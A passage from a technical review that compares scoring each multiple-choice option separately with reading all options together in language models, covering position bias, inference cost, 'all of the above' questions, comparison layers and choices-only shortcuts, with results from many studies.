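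Unlike Crivo's lead, this lead appeared without a reranker and on questions outside the training data. But none of these heads used much of the language model's knowledge. The same model, with no extra training, scored 45.1% on MMLU-Pro by predicting the letter. Panchal's main heads read the full list and learned to reproduce the model's own letter probabilities instead of the labelled answers. They reached 42.6% and 44.3%, using a different prompt and an earlier layer. The rest of the setup thus changed accuracy by more than ten points, compared with a few points for the choice between separate and joint reading. Panchal notes that the benefit of separate reading may not carry over to heads trained on the model's own probabilities.

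### Per-option scoring against letter prediction

Sood and Savelka made the comparison most relevant to letter rewards. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes on five benchmarks. For each size and benchmark, they trained one model to produce the correct letter and another to score each option with the head described earlier. The table shows the per-option model's lead in percentage points, with leads that are statistically significant at the 5% level in bold.

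| Benchmark | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuations) | **2.45** | **1.48** | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | **3.00** | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| PIQA (practical knowledge) | **3.10** | **2.45** | 0.27 | −0.92 |
| SciQ (science) | **2.20** | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | −0.42 | −0.09 | −1.37 | −1.38 |
| Average | 2.07 | 1.10 | −0.16 | −0.56 |

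Sood and Savelka summarise the gain as 2 to 3 points for the two smaller models. This holds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model on four of the five benchmarks, but for the 1.7-billion-parameter model only on PIQA. Above three billion parameters, no difference was significant, and letter prediction scored slightly higher on average. The significance tests account for chance in which questions the benchmarks contain, but not for chance variation in training, since the study reports no repeated runs.

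The letter-prediction models may have been able to use a position shortcut. The published templates print the options in the dataset's order, and neither the templates nor the training settings mention shuffling. If the order was fixed, a model could have memorised the correct letter for each question. But Sood and Savelka did not measure flip rates, so their results don't show whether the models learned this shortcut or whether removing it produced the gain.

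Several other things changed along with the method:

- The letter-prediction models received a chat prompt with all the options, while the per-option models received plain text with one option.
- The per-option models had a newly added head, while the letter-prediction models kept the original output over the whole vocabulary.
- Small training settings differed. For letter prediction, training randomly switched off 5% of the inputs to the added LoRA parameters, a technique called dropout, and the learning rate rose to its full value sooner.
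- Per-option training used one sequence for each option and so took more computation per question on the longer inputs.

Sood and Savelka attribute the shrinking gain to better symbol binding in larger models, which reduces the benefit of avoiding letters. But the gain would also shrink if smaller models relied more on position. Training a letter-prediction model with a new option order in every epoch would help to separate these explanations.

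The study also shows that separate scoring works better when training includes wrong options. Sood and Savelka trained a third set of models only on the correct text, then scored each option by its log-probability. On HellaSwag, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 66.8%, compared with 90.8% for the model trained to score the correct option above the others.

A developer also cannot train a model on letters and switch to separate scoring afterwards without losing accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on letters scored 93.9% on HellaSwag when it answered with a letter, but 68.3% when Sood and Savelka scored its options separately by log-probability. Training had made the model better at choosing the letter without making the text of the correct option correspondingly more probable.

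### Changing the head but not the reading

Sood and Savelka changed both the output and the way the model reads the options, while Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, changed only the output. Rastogi fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B with each of five kinds of head on the same 15 datasets, always putting the full list of options in one prompt. Two of the heads chose among letters or similar codes, and the other three gave each option its own score.

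On test questions from the 15 training datasets, the five heads scored between 81.3% and 82.0%. A head that compared each option with the question by cosine similarity scored 82.0%, and one that used the model's original letter output scored 81.6%. Scoring the options instead of outputting a letter therefore made almost no difference when the model read all the options together. This is some evidence that the gain in Sood and Savelka's smallest model came from separate reading or differences in training rather than the head itself. The evidence is indirect because the two studies used different tasks and amounts of data, and Rastogi ran each version only once.

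The heads differed more on five datasets that Rastogi had left out of training. Average accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 79.4%, and the original letter output scored highest. Its 1.4-point lead over the cosine head came entirely from Belebele, a reading comprehension test with four options, where the letter output scored 76.1% and the cosine head 66.3%.

To find the cause, Rastogi changed the codes that stood for the options, without retraining the model:

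| Codes for the options | Accuracy on Belebele |
|---|---|
| Capital letters | 76.1% |
| Number words | 72.3% |
| Lower-case letters | 67.4% |
| Symbols | 59.3% |
| Cosine head, for comparison | 66.3% |

The advantage almost disappeared with lower-case letters and reversed with symbols. Even when the model was trained as well as tested with lower-case letters, the letter output reached only 69.2%. Rastogi attributes the advantage to pretraining, in which the model learned to associate capital letters with answers. A new scoring head lacks this advantage, which may matter most on exam-like questions for which a developer has little training data.

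Rastogi's results are also consistent with Stekel's explanation that a reranker helps only when the input has the form it was trained on. Every version Rastogi tested read its options as a list. Starting from a Qwen3 reranker instead of the ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on the left-out datasets from 78.0% to 75.9%, and larger rerankers brought no gain either.

Model size mattered more than any of these choices. With the cosine head, increasing the model from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy by 4 points on the training datasets and 11 points on the others.

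### Results on data unlike the training set

Mantha's medical model shows more clearly how a separately scored system transfers, although it has no joint version to compare with. Its best version, which encodes the question and each option separately, scored 57.3% on validation questions from the same source as the training data, but only 46.0% on the test set.

Improvements were also smaller on the test set. A better prompt and better settings raised the accuracy of a version built on Granite-4.2-3B by 18.6 points on the validation questions but by only 9.4 points on the test set. For a version built on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the gains were 15.3 and 8.7 points, respectively.

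Mantha gives two reasons. First, 64.5% of the training questions share their correct answer with at least one other, and the validation questions draw on the same pool of answers. Second, dental questions make up 5% of the training set but 29% of the test set, and the best version answers only 37.6% of them correctly, compared with about 49.5% of the other questions.

The subject mix can explain only part of the drop. If dental questions were as rare in the test set as in the validation set, accuracy would rise from 46.0% to about 49.0%, still leaving a drop of 8 points. Recurring answers are a likely cause of the rest, because knowing which answer texts were right before helps less when the answers change.

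The commercial model Jev was less accurate in one test when asked about each option separately. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) compared Jev's usual way of choosing from a list of options with the method described earlier, in which a program asks a separate yes-or-no question about each option and picks the one with the highest probability. The yes-or-no scores did not depend on which other options were present, but this method chose the correct option 78.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% when Jev chose from a list of the same options.

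The 78.5% already counts every tie for first place as correct, so ties don't explain the gap. A mismatch between the two tasks might explain it. The yes-or-no questions test whether each option is true by itself, and two good options can both receive a high probability even if one is clearly better. The per-option models in the other studies learned scores meant for comparing options. The result therefore counts against this way of using Jev more than against per-option scoring in general.

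### What the extra passes cost

The cost of repeating the text for every option depends on the lengths of the text and the options. With $n$ options of $o$ tokens each and a shared text of $S$ tokens, separate reading processes

$$\frac{n(S+o)}{S+no}$$

times as many tokens as joint reading. For four options of 40 tokens and a 20-token question, the ratio is only 1.3. For a 4,000-token document and 100 options of 5 tokens, it is 89. On MMLU-Pro, Panchal counted 842 tokens per question for separate reading and 180 for the full list, a ratio of 4.7.

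In Stekel's tests, the per-option version needed 5.2 times as many sequences as the joint one on the 37 benchmarks, 6.4 times as many on System1-Arena and 13.1 times as many on a set of text classification tasks. Stekel then timed both versions on the same requests, one at a time, with 1,000 requests on a graphics processor (GPU) and 80 on an ordinary processor (CPU). The table gives the times in milliseconds.

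| Hardware | Measure | Joint | Per-option | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Median | 10.4 | 10.7 | 1.0 |
| GPU | Mean | 13.7 | 59.0 | 4.3 |
| GPU | Slowest 5% begin at | 32.9 | 328.7 | 10 |
| CPU | Median | 21.9 | 41.0 | 1.9 |
| CPU | Mean | 139 | 3,728 | 27 |
| CPU | Slowest 5% begin at | 856 | 27,771 | 32 |

The median times on the GPU are nearly equal because a GPU can process several short sequences at once, and fixed overhead takes up most of the time for a small request. The mean is much higher for per-option scoring because a minority of requests have long texts, many options or many questions. The CPU means are less reliable because a few very long requests dominate a sample of 80.

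For a program that sorts short messages into a few categories on a GPU, the extra computation would hardly be noticeable. It becomes important when a request combines a long document with a large catalogue of tools or a list of 77 to 151 possible intents, as some of the benchmarks do. A service with a strict limit on its slowest responses would be affected first. For a service that runs its hardware at full capacity, the mean increase would matter, whatever the median. Stekel estimates that per-option training with the full Crivo recipe would also take more tokens, about four times as many in the main stages and 23 times as many in the stage with long inputs.

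Left-to-right models can avoid much of this repetition. They process the shared text before they reach an option, so a program can store that computation and reuse it for each option. Rastogi describes this saving for several questions about one text, and notes that it applies when the model answers but not when it trains. An encoder such as Crivo can't reuse the computation this way, because its attention runs in both directions and its representation of the text therefore changes with the option.

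A program can store even more if it encodes the options apart from the question. In one of Panchal's tests, CLM, a model of this kind, answered 14.1 questions per second. When its option vectors were ready in advance, it answered 31.7 per second, 2.25 times as many. Panchal's own model, which read the full list, answered 21.0. Storing the vectors helps only if the same options come up repeatedly. CLM was also much less accurate, averaging 46.4% over eight benchmarks after fine-tuning, compared with about 75% for Panchal's models.

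## Questions that cannot be answered one option at a time

Scoring each option separately hides its position from the model, but it also hides the other options. This matters little for the gas question, because the model can judge whether "carbon dioxide" is correct without seeing the other options. For some other questions, the right answer depends on what else is in the list.

### "All of the above"

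Suppose a test asks "Which of these is a mammal?" twice, with different options:

| Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| whale, bat, dog, all of the above | all of the above |
| whale, trout, eagle, all of the above | whale |

Suppose a question appears twice with different sets of options, and the correct answer is "all of the above" the first time and "whale" the second. A per-option model scores each option without seeing the others, so its scores for "whale" and "all of the above" are the same both times. No training can make it score "all of the above" higher than "whale" the first time and lower the second. At best, it can learn how often "all of the above" is correct and score it accordingly.

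The same limit applies to "none of the above" and to questions that ask for the odd one out. The odd one out among apple, carrot, pear and plum is carrot, but it becomes apple if potato and onion replace pear and plum.

Some of these options also depend on the order of the list. "All of the above" refers to nothing if it comes first, and "both A and C" can change from true to false when those letters label different options. Reordering the options of such a question can change its meaning, so a model that then changes its answer isn't always showing position bias.

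A program can sometimes work out these answers from separate judgements. If a model gives whale, bat and dog each a probability of 0.9 of being a mammal, and its errors are independent, the probability that all three are mammals is 0.9³, or 0.73. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Narrow Decision Models* to decide how urgent a court document is. A written rule defines urgency by the type of act required (such as an appeal or a payment), any injunction or penalty, and the deadline. A program applies this rule to the model's probabilities for the separate questions.

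### The closest match and the more specific truth

In principle, separate scores are enough to answer the question "Which word is closest in meaning to 'big'?" with the options "large", "wide", "heavy" and "loud". How close "wide" is to "big" doesn't depend on the other options, so a model can score each word for closeness and a program can pick the word with the highest score. Li and Wagle, however, give finding the closest match as an example of a task that requires comparison.

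A yes-or-no question such as "Is 'wide' the closest in meaning to 'big'?" can't be answered without the list of options, because the answer depends on whether "large" is also on it. A coarse rating can also fail. If the list contains both "large" and "huge", a model that rates words in steps of ten may give both a 90, leaving them tied.

In a third case, two options are true. Suppose the question is what kind of animal a bat is, and the options are "vertebrate", "mammal", "bird" and "insect". The first two are true, but the expected answer is "mammal" because it is more specific. Scoring each option by its probability of being true can't rank "mammal" above "vertebrate", because every mammal is a vertebrate, so "vertebrate" is always at least as probable.

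Scoring each option for both truth and specificity solves the problem without showing the scorer the other options. "Mammal" scores higher than "vertebrate", which scores higher than "bird". If "mammal" were not an option, "vertebrate" would score highest.

Some evidence suggests that language models choose from a list without judging the other options false. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) turned wrong options into true-or-false questions, and in other questions replaced the right option with "None of the above". Performance fell sharply, even for models that had consistently chosen the same answer in the original format. The researchers suggest that a model picks the most accurate option while treating others as partly correct. If so, a model asked whether each option is true or false would often accept several.

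### Rating each option from 0 to 100

Hanna and Feng measured how well existing models do when they judge options separately. They tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and on the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge. Each request contained the question and one option, presented as a hypothesis about the correct answer. The model reasoned briefly, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the hypothesis was to be correct. A program chose the highest-scoring option.

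The table compares this method with three ways of answering from the full list. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Test | Letter only | Reasoning first | Reasoning, with a vote over rotations | Each option rated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | MMLU | 81.8 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 82.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MMLU | 84.5 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 74.3 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 67.5 |
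| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 59.1 | 65.6 | 70.7 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | ARC | 95.8 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 93.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ARC | 94.5 | 94.3 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 89.4 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 77.2 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 71.5 |

Rating options separately scored higher than asking directly for a letter in three of the eight rows and lower in five. Only three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all three were losses, for Qwen on both tests and for Llama on ARC. Claude's apparent gain on MMLU may come from the scoring, because 35 of its letter-only replies contained no readable answer and were counted as wrong. Claude got 87.2% of the readable replies right, a higher score than it got by rating options separately.

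But the letter-only prompt allowed no reasoning, while the rating prompt asked for some. With reasoning in both, answering from the full list was more accurate than rating each option separately in seven of the eight rows, by 0.9 to 12.1 points. Voting over rotations was more accurate than separate rating in every row, by 1.3 to 16.9 points, and used the same number of requests, four for a four-option question. Voting doesn't guarantee that order has no effect, however.

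Many of the ratings were too coarse to separate the options. At least 99% of the scores from GPT, Qwen and Llama were multiples of five, and about 90% of Llama's were multiples of ten. The correct option tied for the top score on 4.9% of MMLU questions for Claude, 12.7% for GPT, 18.8% for Qwen and 21.2% for Llama. The ARC figures were lower, from 2.8% to 15.4%. A fixed rule that ignored position broke these ties.

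The tie-breaking rule therefore had a large effect on measured accuracy. On MMLU, Qwen would have scored 59.6% if it had lost every such tie and 78.3% if it had won them all, compared with 74.3% for letter-only answers. But ties don't explain most of the errors, because Qwen and Llama gave a wrong option a strictly higher score than the correct one in about two thirds of the questions they got wrong.

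### The cost of options that refer to others

In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, 78 questions had an option such as "all of the above", "none of the above" or "both of the above". Separate rating did much worse than letter-only answers on these questions:

| Model | Letter only | Each option rated alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.6% | 53.8% | −21.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 60.3% | −23.0 |
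| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 44.9% | −19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7% | 46.2% | −11.5 |

These questions make up only 6.8% of the sample, so even a large loss on them has a limited effect on overall accuracy. GPT got 17 fewer of them right with separate rating, which lowered its overall accuracy by 1.5 points. On the other 1,062 questions, it scored 84.7% with separate rating and 82.3% with letters. Qwen got 77 fewer questions right overall, but only 15 of those had an option that referred to others, so most of its loss has a different cause.

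These questions can also make a model appear to have a position bias when it never sees a position. An option that referred to other options was correct in 41 of the 78 questions, and in 37 of those it was at D. When GPT rated each option separately, it got 77.4% right when the answer was at D, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% at the other positions. Leaving out the 41 questions raised the figure for D to 82.6%, so most of the apparent bias against D came from options that refer to others, which tend to be at D.

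ARC had only 15 questions with such options. Three of the models did equally well on them with both methods, while Llama fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. With so few questions, these results are weak evidence of how much the loss varies between tests.

In another experiment, Hanna and Feng hid all the options from the models. The models wrote a short answer to each question, and a program matched it to an option, mainly by similarity of meaning. The order of the options could not affect the result, but accuracy on MMLU was only 37% to 47%. When the models saw the options before writing, accuracy with the same matching program was 59% to 86%. Seeing the options probably helped the models phrase their answers in words the program could match. When a language model did the matching instead, hiding the options lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 4.7 points.

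The ratings in these experiments came from ordinary chat models that were prompted, not trained, to score options, and the researchers tried only one wording of the prompt. The results are good evidence against asking an existing model for separate ratings, but weaker evidence about a model trained for the task.

### Twelve questions on JevBench

Li and Wagle also argue that scoring options in isolation makes them harder to compare, and cite results from JevBench, a benchmark for decision models that has 231 public questions. Their own system, which reads all the options in one list, scored 81.4%. LLM2Jev, which asks a separate yes-or-no question about each option, scored 76.2%. Both systems use the language model Qwen3.5-4B without further training.

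The gap is 12 questions, 188 correct answers against 176. By an exact sign test, that gap is significant at the 5% level only if there were about 30 or fewer questions that exactly one of the two systems got right. Li and Wagle don't report how many such questions there were, and they take LLM2Jev's score from the project's own run.

The two systems also use different prompts and ask for different kinds of answer, and these choices affect the score. A third system, open-alternative-jev, uses the same untrained model and reads the options together, but scored only 74.0% on the official leaderboard and 75.8% in Li and Wagle's own test. The gap between the two systems that read the full list is larger than the gap between the better of them and the isolated system. The comparison is consistent with isolation lowering accuracy, but it can't separate that effect from the effect of the prompt.

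Li and Wagle do not say which kinds of question LLM2Jev got wrong. If most of the 12 questions required a comparison or had "none of the above" as an option, their explanation would be much stronger.

### Training scores to be comparable

One reply to these results is that training can make a model's scores comparable across options. A prompt for a rating doesn't define what 80 means, so the same score may mean different things for different options. The softmax loss described earlier lowers the score of a wrong option relative to the right one, so the model learns a common scale.

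If "mammal" and "vertebrate" both score 3 in the bat question and the other options score far less, a softmax gives each of the two a probability of about 0.5, so training raises "mammal" and lowers "vertebrate" until their scores clearly differ. This never requires the model to treat "vertebrate" as false. True-or-false training on the same answer key would label it false, which contradicts the facts and any question where "vertebrate" is the correct answer.

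This kind of training can also reduce ties, because a trained head produces a raw number rather than a round one. The Crivo results partly support the reply, since the trained per-option version did at least as well on average as the joint version. But softmax training can't make a per-option model answer both mammal questions correctly, because the proof that no pair of scores answers both holds however the model learned its scores.

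### Comparing options after reading them separately

Another solution is to let the options interact only after the model has read each one in isolation. Antunes and colleagues, who work at the software company Softplan, built a decision model this way for tasks such as sending a court document to the right department. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder reads the document, the question and all the options in a single pass, using the isolated layout described earlier. The document and the question can't attend to the options either, so no information passes between options.
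2. The model takes one vector from the marker in front of each option.
3. A small network of two attention layers updates each option's vector using the vectors of the other options. It receives no position numbers.
4. A final network combines each updated vector with a vector for the question to produce a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In simplified form, a layer in the third step changes the vector $o_k$ of option $k$ to

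$$o_k' = o_k + \sum_j \beta_{kj} V o_j$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weight $\beta_{kj}$ depends on the content of options $k$ and $j$ but not on their places in the list. Each option therefore keeps its score when it moves, as it does with per-option scoring.

This stage gives the model a way to answer both mammal questions. If the vectors for whale, bat and dog each indicate that the animal is a mammal, the vector for "all of the above" can combine that information, and its score can rise. If the list included trout and eagle, the combined information would be different. The model still couldn't interpret "both A and C" unless the option texts included their letters.

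Unlike per-option scoring, the design makes every score depend on the whole set of options, so a new option can change the ranking of the existing ones. This dependence is necessary for "all of the above", but it also means that an irrelevant option could change the answer.

### What the tests of the comparison stage show

Antunes and colleagues shuffled the options of 905 questions, and the model never changed its answer to any of them. The largest change in any probability was about two millionths, which is consistent with rounding. On the same questions, an untrained language model with 0.6 billion parameters changed 41% of its answers.

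To measure the value of comparison, they refitted the same final scoring network on three kinds of input from the trained model:

| Input to the final scoring network | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each option's own vector | 1.181 | 65.5% |
| Own vector plus summary statistics of the other options | 1.266 | 65.5% |
| Vector after the comparison stage | 0.799 | 70.5% |

Summary statistics of the other options, including their average and maximum, didn't help, so the gain seems to require letting each option attend to the others individually. The fall in loss from 1.181 to 0.799 is large, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct option from 0.31 to 0.45.

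However, the experiment probably overstates the benefit. The encoder had been trained together with the comparison stage, so it had learned to produce vectors for that stage to process. Because only the final network was refitted, the encoder could not adapt to the stage's removal. A fairer test would train a second model from the start with no comparison stage.

The option "none of these" is a more specific test, because it is right only when every other option is wrong. It appeared in 627 questions and was the correct answer in 146. The researchers compared three ways of detecting when it was correct, and the table shows the two best. One used the probability of "none of these" after the comparison stage. The other scored separately how well each option fits the question, before the options interact, and chose "none of these" when even the best score was low.

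| Method | Cases found | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after comparison | 25% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| Best separate fit score | 66% | 29% | 0.76 |

AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random question where "none of these" is correct above a random one where it isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The two methods in the table had almost the same AUROC. The third, which falls back to the parent department in a chart of the organisation, was the weakest, at 0.68. The large differences in the other columns mostly reflect the threshold each method uses for answering "none of these". Letting the model compare the options therefore added little here to a simple rule for combining separate scores.

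Antunes and colleagues also trained a model that rereads the document for every option and never compares the options. With the same amount of computation, its loss was 1.024, compared with 0.819 for the single-pass design. But rereading the document used most of that computation, so the model saw only about 4,300 questions in training, while the single-pass model saw about 27,600. The result shows that the single-pass design is efficient, but not how much of its advantage came from comparing options.

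All of these tests used public datasets and invented documents, and none included "all of the above" as an option. They show that option order doesn't affect the answers and suggest that comparison can improve them. It is still unknown whether the stage can learn to handle options that refer to other options.

### When comparison makes a difference

Research on search engines shows more clearly when comparison is useful. *Set-Encoder* (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) presents a reranker that reads each passage in a separate sequence with the search query. Each sequence also contains a special token, always at the same position number. Tokens in one passage can attend to the special tokens of the others, so information can pass between passages without revealing their order. This exchange happens while the encoder is reading the passages, whereas in Antunes and colleagues' model it happens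 only after the encoder has finished.

On standard tests of ranking by relevance, this exchange brought no clear benefit. Schlatt and colleagues compared 330-million-parameter versions with and without it in four settings. The version with the exchange scored higher in two and lower in two, by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that the exchange didn't help partly because the people who made the tests judged each passage's relevance separately, so the other passages held no information about the right score.

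They also found that the model had not learned to use its special tokens to share information. To teach it to, they added a copy of one passage to each training list and had the model identify the duplicate. They then trained it to rank passages higher if they were both relevant and new, and lower if they were near-copies of earlier passages. A passage's value in that task depends on the other passages, and the model beat the version without information sharing.

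The same may be true of multiple-choice questions. If every training question is like the gas question, training does little to teach a comparison stage what "all of the above" means. A developer who needs the model to handle such options would have to train it on some lists where they are correct and others where they are wrong.

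## Shortcuts in the option texts that separate scoring leaves in place

Separate scoring hides an option's position, but a model can still favour some texts whatever the question. If right options tend to be longer than wrong ones, more carefully hedged, or worded in a different style, the model can learn to pick them by those features during training.

A scorer could ignore the question and add 0.2 to an option's score for each word. If four options have 3, 3, 4 and 12 words, the softmax then gives the longest one a probability of 0.65.

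Researchers look for cues in the option texts by giving a model the options without the question. The model's accuracy on this test is called choices-only accuracy. If the options contain no cues to the answer, it should equal the accuracy of random guessing.

### How much the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the options alone, then tested it on new questions. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on a random half of the test questions and tested on the other half. The last column below corrects for guessing as in the Crivo experiment, so 0 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

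| Benchmark | Guessing | Choices-only accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
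| GoldenSwag (a cleaned subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

Several of these benchmarks were meant to repair or extend an older one. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag questions, selected to reduce HellaSwag's known flaws, and models prompted without the question score lower on it. After fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-4B scored 6 points higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA originally had four options per question, and a model could answer many questions by finding the odd one out. The revised version has one right and one wrong option per question, and the 83% in the table is for this version.

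Adding options written by a language model did not help either. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU's four options to ten by adding wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and choices-only skill is almost twice as high on it as on MMLU. YourBench, a tool that writes whole questions from documents, produced an imitation of MMLU on which the fine-tuned model scored 61%, compared with 39% on MMLU.

Fine-tuning matters here because per-option scorers are fine-tuned too. Without it, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so a prompted test would have missed much of what a model can learn to exploit. But Chandak and colleagues point out that a model able to use such a shortcut may not use it when it is also given the question.

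Their model also read all the options together, so it could make comparisons that a per-option scorer can't. In one MMLU-Pro question about a change in entropy, nine options end in "J/K" and the correct one is just "0". A scorer that reads only "0" can't tell that the other options have units. In another question, the correct option lists six parts of a cell, while most of the others list three. A per-option scorer can still use that cue by giving longer options higher scores. The table therefore shows how much a model can infer about the answer from the full list of options, and a per-option scorer might infer less.

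### Single options, whole lists and memory

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) had already found the effect in models that were only prompted. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, they gave four open models from 2023 the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions, along with a few solved examples. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag.

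The first experiment tested whether the models had memorised the answers. One prompt gave the question and put the text of the correct option beside all four letters, so only memory of the published letter could help a model choose. A second prompt left the option texts blank, and a third omitted the options entirely. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

This is good evidence against the model having memorised a letter for each question. It doesn't rule out that the model memorised the answer's text, because each option included its text, which is all a per-option scorer can memorise.

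In an experiment closer to separate scoring, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. A model scored $1/n$ if it called $n$ options true and the correct one was among them, 0 if it called only wrong options true, and 0.25 if it called none true. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw the four options together, so part of their success depended on comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested did better with single options, which fits the earlier finding that many of HellaSwag's wrong endings read strangely even by themselves.

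A model can also sometimes infer a question from its options. When LLaMA-2 was given only the options for an ARC question, guessed the question and then answered its own guess, it sometimes chose the correct option. In 43 such cases where the guessed question was answerable, 42% of the guesses had the same meaning as the original. A high score from the options alone can therefore reflect some real reasoning.

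Newer models still do well when they see only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 55.7% accuracy on ARC this way. Letting models reason before answering raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 comparisons.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute models' accuracy without the questions to memorization. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, they tested 17 open models on six benchmarks with the questions removed. Shuffling the options barely changed accuracy, which on ARC averaged 38.4% before and 38.2% after. When they kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same subject, Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%.

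They conclude that models mostly remember particular combinations of options from leaked test data. But replacing the wrong options also removes the comparisons between options and the clues to the missing question, so the drop in accuracy is consistent with all three explanations. The remaining 35.3% accuracy is more relevant to per-option scoring. It is still 10 points above guessing, and that margin must come largely from the text of the correct options and the replacements, each considered separately.

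A training experiment supports their view more strongly. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on test questions from 15 subjects of CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark. Choices-only accuracy on those subjects rose from 33.3% to 62.9%, but on 15 other subjects it rose only from 32.0% to 34.4%. Leaked questions can thus produce a high score, though the experiment doesn't show that they did so in the released models. When they repeated the experiment with LLaMA-2 7B on MMLU, accuracy on the subjects left out of training rose by 8.8 points, which suggests that the model also learned cues that carry over to new questions.

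### Options that read like real law

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* provides the clearest test of current models, using 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. One question asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the first as real law without seeing the question.

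Simple cues are little help in finding the correct option in this exam. Always choosing the option with the most words is right 30.1% of the time, and the correct option is on average only 2.6 characters longer than a wrong one.

A preference for one position can look like recognition of the text. The experiment mentioned earlier, which hid 400 questions and moved each correct option through all four positions, can separate the two. Let $q_j$ be the share of the time a model chooses position $j$. If the model pays no attention to what the options say, its accuracy with the correct option at $j$ is just $q_j$. The model always chooses one of the four positions, so

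$$A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 = q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 = 1$$

A model that ignored the options' content and chose the four positions 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time would have those same accuracies when the correct answer was in each position, for an average of 25%. The four accuracies add up to 100% however uneven the preference is, so any excess over 100% comes from the content of the options.

The table gives the results.

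| Model | Gap between best and worst position | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9% to 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5% to 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1% to 54.2% |

Nova Pro had some position bias, but its average accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing. Sonnet's bias was much stronger. It chose the last position 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 65.0% when the correct option was last and 12.2% when it was first. Both figures are higher than position bias alone would produce, so Sonnet also recognised some of the texts. GPT-5.6 chose the four positions almost equally often and answered half the questions correctly wherever the correct option was placed.

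The study concludes that reordering the options, the usual remedy for position bias, does nothing about an option that a model can recognise from its wording alone. The same should hold for scoring each option separately, because "various everyday transactions" is recognisably not legal language even without the other three options. The study did not test a model that reads the options separately, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

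On a larger set of 8,128 questions in their published order, the study subtracts the score that a model would get from its position habit alone. That score is $\sum_j q_j k_j$, where $q_j$ is the share of the model's choices at position $j$ and $k_j$ is the share of correct answers there. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2% without the questions, but its habit alone would get 28.7%, because it chose A 92% of the time and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Of 18 models, four scored well above what their habit would get: GPT-5.6 by 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. The other 14 scored at most 3.1 points above theirs.

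Memorization does not seem to be the main cause of these results, although the exam has been public since 2024. When asked for the exact words of a hidden wrong option, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced them almost perfectly in 8.6% of cases. It answered those questions no better than the rest when the question text was hidden. This does not rule out a role for leaked questions in the older models that Cao and colleagues tested.

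### Filtering questions and rewriting wrong options

A dataset's makers could delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. The 8,128 legal questions are those that remained after such a filter. The study showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, in eight random orders, and removed the question if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. On the remaining questions, Haiku's choices-only accuracy was 20.4%, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5% on them.

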